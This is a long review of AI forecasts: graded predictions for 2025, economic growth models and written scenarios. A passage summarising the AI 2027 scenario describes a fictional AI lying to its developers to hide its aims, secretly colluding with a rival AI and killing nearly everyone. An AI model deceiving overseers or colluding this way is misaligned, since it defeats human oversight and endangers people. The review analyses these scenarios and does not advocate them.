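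On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems. This is stronger evidence against Todd than a single event would be, since a 7% forecast should come true about one time in 14. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes one mathematician who had thought one of the results "complete science fiction", and another who found a favourite trick of his own in two solutions to very different problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems.

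Todd, like others, had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now treat each such sign as unremarkable once it has appeared.

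Researchers' other dates are not necessarily 17 times too late as well. Few other jobs produce work that a computer can check so reliably, and the laundry forecast was too early.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents were mostly junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

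| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
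| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck, because it pooled two groups that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. People who answered before the announcement were far too low, with a median below 24%, while those who answered afterwards were about ten points too high.

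The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a better figure and the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, the forecast would have reached only about $19 billion. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench, but only 58% of the time for revenue.

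The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from medium to high. Epoch AI counts that as having happened, though this took some judgement because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. Binksmith and colleagues had said in May 2025 that they would not be able to settle the question.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made dated predictions in April 2025, which its authors could later check one by one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) expresses each result as a pace. If something took twice as long as the scenario had allowed, the pace was 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%.

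The total depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories, which they prefer, gives 58–66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, short of the predicted 85%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace the project had intended to forecast, but only 66% of the pace it published, because the published graph contained an error.

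In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, by the same arithmetic, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But the February grades cover only 2025, before AI was supposed to speed up its own development much. They support the scenario's account of ordinary progress but barely test its prediction of an intelligence explosion.

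### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the number of radiologists in the United States instead grew 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. There is still a shortage. The site marks Hinton wrong because employment grew, which is a fair test of his advice but not of his claim about what deep learning could do. Programs did get very good at reading particular kinds of scan, but radiologists also have other duties, and hospitals ordered more scans.

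The site has also marked predictions about 2025 by three company leaders as wrong. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei said AI would write 90% of code. Musk's prediction was the furthest off. Amodei's seems to have been premature, at least for his own company, where AI wrote more than 80% of the code by May 2026. Whether Altman was wrong depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it fairly accurate to say that AI agents functioned more like employees in 2025.

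Only one of the five predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This poor record may partly reflect how the site chooses predictions. It picks "the loudest public predictions", and extreme predictions tend to get more attention.

A fairer test is to grade every prediction a forecaster made in a given year. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, does this with its own predictions. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the review marked two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and that it counts a prediction as right only if every part comes true. The last of this year's nine predictions is "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that nobody will know how to grade it because it comes with no definition.

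### From one-year questions to AGI dates

Some forecasts have been too early and others too late, so no simple correction will fix the next one. Someone who had learned from Simon's error to distrust early dates would have done worse than most people in December 2024. Distrusting late dates now because of the mathematics results may be the opposite mistake.

Forecasts that GDP and employment would barely change, including Todd's, have held up. A Stanford panel concluded in November 2026 that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. But these forecasts were easy to get right, because the economy rarely changes much in 18 months. A forecaster who predicts no visible change every year will be right until the year a large change happens. AI revenue can also grow fast while the overall economy changes little, since a hundred billion dollars is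 only about 0.3% of America's yearly output.

Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted benchmark scores well, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was well within chance. The year's benchmark results therefore gave little reason to favor either group's dates, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that accurate benchmark predictions would "naively" be a reason to trust the respondents' AGI dates.

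The groups can be similarly accurate because they may disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Lifland and Erdil have differed in this way. Two people can both expect a model to score 90% on a programming test, but one may think programming would then be nearly automated while the other thinks the hard part has not begun, and the test result won't show which of them is right.

Small errors also grow over time. If one forecaster expects a measure of AI ability to double every year and another expects it to grow by 60% a year, their forecasts for next year differ by a factor of 1.25, which noise in a single benchmark can easily hide. After ten years they differ by a factor of nine. Many early dates also depend on AI taking over AI research, which a one-year record does not include.

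Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on what AI does outside the laboratory. Forecasters had the least data to extrapolate from on this, which is probably part of why they predicted only half of the revenue and expected three times as much public concern as there was.

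## Economic models of the effects

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ even more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Cunningham (2025) lists published estimates of the extra growth per year: 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points from OECD researchers, 0.29 from researchers at the European Central Bank, and about 30 from Epoch AI. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one that grows 30% a year doubles in less than three.

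Most of these forecasters start by dividing the economy into tasks and estimating which ones machines will take over. They disagree about how many tasks that is, how much the remaining human tasks limit the rest of the economy, and whether the extra output pays for more machines and ideas.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%. He therefore needs only the share of work that AI makes cheaper and the size of the saving:

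| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that AI could affect | 19.9% | A 2023 rating of tasks by what language models could speed up |
| Part of that work worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision systems |
| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | The average of two experiments, one in customer support (14%) and one in writing (40%) |
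| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | Industry accounts |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6% of all work, and multiplying the last two gives a cost saving of 14.4%. The product of these two figures is a 0.66% rise in productivity over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53% because the early experiments covered easy tasks. He expects GDP to rise by about 1%, since firms will also invest more.

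The 23% figure is the most out of date. It is based on whether a firm would save money by building its own vision system for a particular job, but firms can now rent a general model by the minute. By Todd's figures, people were already doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, more than the 4.6% Acemoglu assumed for a decade, though the two measures weight tasks differently. The 19.9% figure is based on the models of 2023, which could not work alone for hours.

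The 27% figure has held up better, at least for AI used as an assistant. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in real workplaces. An AI that does a whole job unsupervised could save much more. The AI models of 2026 do not obviously change labour's share of costs.

Other researchers have used newer numbers in the same framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned several of Acemoglu's choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

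*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives the largest of these estimates, a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and the labour share (57%). This leaves out the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate (23%), which would reduce the estimate to 4.6%. The calculation also uses the 175.1% productivity gain in place of a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64% less per unit of output. Using 64% instead gives a gain of about 7% without the 23% and under 2% with it.

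Acemoglu's method could not produce explosive growth with any inputs. Even if AI could do all work, all of it were worth automating and the labour became free, his calculation would give a total gain of 53.5%, or 4.4% a year for ten years. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, so it is reasonable for estimating how chatbots affect office work but poorly suited to AGI.

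### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A model of large changes has to say what happens when machines become extremely good at some tasks and useless at others. In the simplest version, every product needs every task in fixed proportions. Making one unit used to take an hour of work. Machines now do a share *a* of the tasks, *x* times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed. The unit takes a/x + (1 − a) hours, so output, compared with today's, is

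1 / (a/x + (1 − a))

| Share automated (a) | Machines 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With half the tasks automated, going from machines that are ten times as fast to infinitely fast ones adds only 10% to output. Automating more tasks has a much larger effect. Going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises the limit on output tenfold, and automating the last 1% removes the limit.

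In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled how automation affects long-run growth. As automated goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines still can't do, such as nursing, and the economy grows at the pace of its slowest essential parts. Charles Jones calls these parts "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers are everywhere, yet their share of the economy's income has fallen because their prices dropped so fast. In the 2019 model, however, growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

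How much a weak link hurts depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, it can't at all. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

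(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at an elasticity of one half, infinitely productive software adds only about 2% to GDP. If AI takes over all cognitive work, which the modelers put at a third of GDP, the gain is 18% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 and 50% at one half. At three quarters, output more than triples.

The 18% is surprisingly small, partly because holding everything else the same means assuming that the lawyers and programmers AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, assume instead that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. If 90% of tasks are automated and the elasticity is one half, output then rises 100-fold, compared with 10-fold if nothing moves. By the same method, Jones and Tonetti's 18% becomes about 78%. The true effect would be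 somewhere in between, since a tax lawyer might learn to rewire houses but would need a few years to do so.

### Weak links over time

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, but they let workers and capital move between tasks. They first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from giving machines more tasks. If American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

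These estimates depend on knowing which tasks machines took over and when, and no statistical agency records that. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and date their automation. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

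In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income means the equations have stopped describing anything real, but growth would be enormous well before then. The second simulation starts in 2020 at 4.2% growth, about twice what the United States was achieving, so its figures for the early years are already too high.

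The slow simulation is also close to a threshold. Growth eventually explodes if a combined measure of feedback is above 1, and Jones and Tonetti get 0.95 for the business sector. In their rough formula for this measure, raising the initial rate of automation from 1.7% a year to 1.8% is enough to push it above 1. The next few decades would look almost the same either way, so historical data can't show whether the economy is above the threshold.

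Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from Jones's work that AI can improve very fast and still add little to growth in the medium term. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. But one can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly on the view that machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

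### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. In 2021, Davidson made an early full case that AI could cause it in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. Erdil and Besiroglu review the arguments on both sides and conclude that widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century.

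The first argument is about copying workers. An economy can build factories as fast as it can pay for them, but raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years. If machines can do the work, money can buy more labour too. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 to build and adds $50,000 of output a year. If owners spend 30% of that output on more machines, the machine workforce grows by 30% a year, even without new inventions.

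Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculation also includes the ordinary capital that workers need. They estimate that computing equal to a human brain costs about $15,000, and find that growth passes 30% a year if society saves and invests at least 20% of its income, a normal rate for a rich country. Some estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 a worker. Growth would then reach 30% only if people saved everything they earned. If every digital worker needed an industrial welding robot, for which Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000, the required saving rate would be over 80%. Falling prices for chips and robots would lower the required rate.

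The second argument is about ideas. Two factories produce twice as much as one, but a better design improves every factory at once. When machines do all the work, extra output buys more machines and also more research, and the research makes all the machines more productive. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, which weakens the effect. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data that doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. If doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β, growth accelerates whenever

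β + 0.32 > 1

With β equal to 1, as in the factory example, the condition holds easily. It fails only if β is below 0.68, which could happen if land, energy or something else that investment can't increase becomes scarce. This feedback resembles the one behind an intelligence explosion, but it runs through the whole economy and also needs machines that can do physical work.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider the objections and judge each one unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Land and energy will eventually run out, but the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, which leaves room for a lot of growth first. Building things takes time, yet China sustained growth of about 10% a year. Regulation could block automation, but a government that did so would give up a very large economic and military advantage, and other countries might not join it. Several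 of the objections could be right at once, though, because they all get stronger if tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

I find the timing objection the hardest to dismiss.

A 10,000-fold rise in output counts as explosive growth if it takes less than 35 years, but spread over 80 years it means growth of only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the slowest plausible path from AI's first noticeable economic effects to full automation takes 30 to 40 years. They add that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because they were holding back all the others, so growth would be fastest near the end.

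### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates these forces together. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. That raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. With the default settings, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast in which two economists assess the model.

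That speed comes largely from how the simulation sets investment. A single planner makes every decision for the benefit of all consumers and, by default, knows exactly how much computing power full automation needs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Either the world is investing far too little in AI, or real investors have information that the planner lacks. Real investors certainly face more risk, and GATE has an optional setting for uncertainty that makes the planner more cautious.

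Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls some of the model's results unrealistic and advises against taking them at face value. The model overstates growth by letting software replace every kind of worker without robots, and understates it by leaving out progress in all other technologies. Epoch AI worries that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until the numbers look sensible may be forcing the answer they wanted. The warning is fair, but leaving out robots is also a choice, and it raises the growth estimate.

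The research organisation RAND compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was higher in the second by an average of 3.8 percentage points, with a median difference of 2.6 points.

### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year. The working paper of the same title compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

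The economists arrived at this number even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance that progress by 2030 would be at least moderate, with AI running partly autonomous laboratories and finishing five-day programming jobs. They gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI manages companies as well as a good chief executive and robots do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was 3.5%, and their 80% range for 2050 was 1% to 7%. LEAP's experts gave a median of 5% for advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress.

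Weak links can't easily explain the 3.5%, because the rapid scenario removes most of them. The economists' written reasons included slow adoption, shortages of chips and electricity, ageing populations and trade wars. These are good reasons to expect little change by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to put the robots to work. Some respondents also thought growth would slow if people left the workforce, which is true only if machines can't do what those people did.

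In the rapid scenario, the same economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the drop, or 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939.

### What has shown up so far

Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025. This figure mostly measures how much companies are buying. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later gets useful work out of it.

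Gains in productivity are harder to see, perhaps because they are still small. If workers used AI for 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025, and Acemoglu's savings applied to all of those tasks, productivity would be roughly 0.8% higher. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. The Stanford panel could therefore be right that AI "is not yet paying its way" even if many people are getting real help from it.

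The evidence on employment is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Firms may be hiring fewer beginners before they change anything for existing staff, which would fit both results, but other causes, such as higher interest rates, could also have reduced hiring. According to an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, most economists "still do not see much evidence" of disruption but are starting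 to take the possibility seriously. All of these data predate the strongest models of 2026.

AI could raise or lower wages. Jones notes that radiologists now earn more than they did in 2016, when Hinton predicted that AI would replace them. If AI does three quarters of the tasks in a job, the worker can spend all her time on the remaining quarter, and her pay may rise because those tasks are now the scarce part. If AI does all of them, as a self-driving car does for an Uber driver, pay falls. Pay could therefore rise while a job is partly automated and still fall later.

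### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a fixed list of tasks, so they can't easily represent a new kind of product. In Jones and Tonetti's model, adding a task could even reduce output, because the task would be another potential weak link. Jones and Tonetti instead treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and then a satellite-guided tractor. It is much less clear which old task a cure for dementia would improve. GDP also misses much of the value of free products, although Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

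Average income also doesn't measure how income is distributed. GATE has one representative household and no wages. In the simulations where machines take over every task, all income goes to the owners of capital, so a person who owned no capital would earn nothing even as average income approached infinity. Jones points out that there would be a great deal to redistribute, but someone would have to decide to do it. That is uncertain even for modest policies. In the survey, about 72% of the economists supported retraining for displaced workers, but they gave it a 10% chance of happening. A job guarantee had the support of 57% of the public and 14% of the economists.

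Political power could shift along with income. A government that raises most of its taxes from a few AI companies may become less responsive to voters than one that depends on millions of workers. None of these models includes such a shift, or a war over who controls the technology. Some of the survey's respondents wondered whether the United States would still exist if growth became very fast.

The models also assume that people stay in control of the machines. RAND acknowledges that its faster world requires safe and aligned AI systems, "which are unproven". Jones argues that weak links could make the dangers arrive before the benefits, because large gains have to wait until machines can do nearly everything, while damage to one essential link can stop the whole chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system.

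Jones has tried to estimate how much avoiding this risk is worth. American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, avoiding it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, even without counting future generations. Jones acknowledges that this calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. He thinks spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify.

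## Written scenarios and impact scales

Economic models leave out elections, thefts, wars and entirely new inventions, though any of these could change people's lives more than an extra percentage point of economic growth. A forecaster can include them by writing a scenario, a detailed account of one possible future, or can skip the details and rate AI's overall impact against that of past technologies such as electricity.

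### Writing *AI 2027*

Five people wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) one period at a time. They first covered the period from the time of writing to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended trends in computing power, training methods and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

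AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By March, 200,000 copies of the next model do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Training methods improve only four times as fast as usual, because coding is just one part of research. Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its real aims. The news leaks, and the company has to decide whether to carry on.

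In the "race" ending, the AI wins the trust of the American government, secretly makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee votes 6–4 to go back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. The company then builds a superintelligence that does what its overseers want, which leaves a very small group of people in control of it.

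The race ending is better evidence than the second ending of what the writers expected. They reached the race ending without aiming for it, but the AI Futures Project explains that they steered the second one towards a good outcome and found it harder to write.

The scenario is very specific up to mid-2027. It gives the power consumption of OpenBrain's data centres, the number of officials who know about its best model (50) and the type of contract it signs with the Pentagon. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they are "not at all confident" about the type of contract and chose one to be concrete.

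The scenario gives less detail after superintelligence arrives. Each of the early months of 2027 has its own chapter, but in the race ending a single chapter covers all of 2028. The AI gives "extremely compelling advice", but the reader never sees any of it. Fusion power and cures for many diseases are covered in one sentence. Both endings describe, in nearly the same words, AI systems in government managing the loss of jobs so well that people are "happy to be replaced". They give little detail about how the systems do this or what a former nurse or accountant does all day.

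Factories are an exception. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so the writers estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories could produce 100,000 robots a month. But they warn that the story is much less grounded after 2026, and that AI could progress from the level of a research engineer to better than all humans up to five times slower or faster than they describe. They have since moved their dates. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, with even less history to learn from.

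### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* begins roughly where the detailed part of *AI 2027* ends. He assumes that "powerful AI" already exists and describes what it could achieve in five to ten years if everything goes right.

Amodei argues that the medical progress human scientists would make in the next 50 to 100 years without AI could happen about ten times faster with it. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, often much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He concludes that biology is short of ingenuity, which AI could supply. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress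 in one year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

This method gives Amodei a list of predictions that readers can check one by one. He expects prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, thinks cancer could fall by 95% or more, and suggests that people might live to 150. The cancer figure goes somewhat beyond his own trend, because death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by 87% over a century. A 95% cut would take almost 150 years. The lifespan figure has less support. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially of children. That gain can't be repeated, so the next doubling would have to come from slowing ageing, which nobody has yet done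 in people.

Amodei and *AI 2027* differ on how much the physical world will slow AI down. Amodei expects AI to speed up biology tenfold. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, an AI that is not yet superintelligent expects it could bring about decades of progress within two years and "aeons" over the following ten.

### Five futures for British officials

Governments use scenarios differently. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which came out in June, describes five futures against which British officials can test their policies:

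| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little disruption and little economic gain |
| Open Frontier | The same | Wide use, considerable job losses, harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | As good as most people at most mental tasks | People stay involved in most work; an economic boom |
| Transformation Economy | The same | People drop out of most work; profits go mainly abroad |
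| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | Fast growth, widespread job losses, severe danger from misaligned AI |

For the first edition, the office and more than 70 experts picked five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Two extreme outcomes for each gave 32 combinations. The office removed those that made no sense, and the experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The new edition keeps the method but treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

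Two pairs of scenarios have the same level of AI but very different effects. Officials can compare the scenarios in each pair to see which effects depend on the technology and which on how people use it. A single scenario couldn't show this. However, the highest level of AI has only one scenario, a dangerous one. The office assumes the British government takes no action, so that officials can use the scenarios to test possible actions, and says better futures are possible with the right intervention.

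The office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is. That avoids false precision, but a busy reader may assume that all five are equally likely, or that the middle one is the forecast. The office does make some predictions elsewhere in the document, for example that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI.

### The Technological Richter Scale

In his 2024 book *On the Edge*, the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver proposed a scale for a technology's impact. Mowshowitz's post *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* reproduces the definitions. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for. As with earthquakes, each level is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common.

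LEAP uses this scale to ask how large AI's impact will be by 2040. In the spring 2026 survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts divided their probability like this, on average:

| Level | Silver's examples | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards, social media (7); Post-it notes (6) | 30% |
| 8, technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet | 35% |
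| 9, technology of the millennium | Fire, agriculture, the printing press | 24% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | AI taking over humanity's dominant position | 11% |

These forecasts have risen since summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The chance experts gave to level 9 or above rose less, from the 32% that *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported in 2025 to 35% now. Most of the movement therefore seems to have been from level 7 or below to level 8.

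If each level really is ten times the one below, the experts' mean of about 8, a level comparable to electricity, badly understates the average impact they expect. If everything at level 7 or lower counts as one unit, level 8 counts as 10, level 9 as 100 and level 10 as 1,000. The average is then about 138 units, which is above level 9, and the 11% chance of level 10 accounts for four-fifths of it.

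That calculation takes the tenfold steps literally, but nobody can measure a technology's impact the way a seismograph measures ground movement. There is no way to show, for example, that the printing press had ten times the impact of the car. Silver's ratings are also open to dispute. He put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, at level 7, but Mowshowitz's readers voted it less important than several inventions at level 6, including the microwave oven.

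### What “like electricity” commits a forecaster to

Someone who chooses level 8 predicts broad disruption throughout society, but not necessarily mass unemployment. Nor does she necessarily predict unusually fast growth, because income per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year while electricity spread. Her forecast is compatible with the economists' modest growth figures, with the Government Office for Science's Augmented Growth scenario, and probably with its Transformation Economy scenario.

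Level 9 is vaguer because agriculture and the printing press changed life in such different ways. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread, and it made cities and states possible while leaving many early farmers shorter and sicker than the hunters before them. The printing press spread across Europe in decades, and most people kept working in the fields. A forecaster who chooses level 9 for 2040 expects a change as large as one of these within about 14 years, but she might mean a new way of living for everyone or a new way of spreading ideas.

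The scale also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so level 10 could mean the end of disease or the end of humanity. The definitions of level 10 differ too, and an AI could meet one without meeting the other. Silver's example is about who is in control. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* defines a level-10 AI as one that can do almost anything people can, together with robots nearly as able and big advances in materials and manufacturing.

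LEAP's experts give a 35% chance that AI's impact will reach level 9 or above by 2040, but their forecasts of AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2039. One figure comes from medians and the other is a mean, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, many experts apparently think AI could have as much impact as agriculture or printing before it can do nearly all office work. Mowshowitz finds it hard to imagine AI stopping at level 9, because he expects any AI that powerful to lead to superintelligence. The experts, however, consider level 9 more than twice as likely as level 10.

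### Why a detailed story persuades

Adding a detail to a forecast can't make it more likely to come true, but it often makes people believe it more. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this error, called the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Then they asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The students chose the second answer 85% of the time, though it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but more than half still made the mistake when the wording ruled that out.

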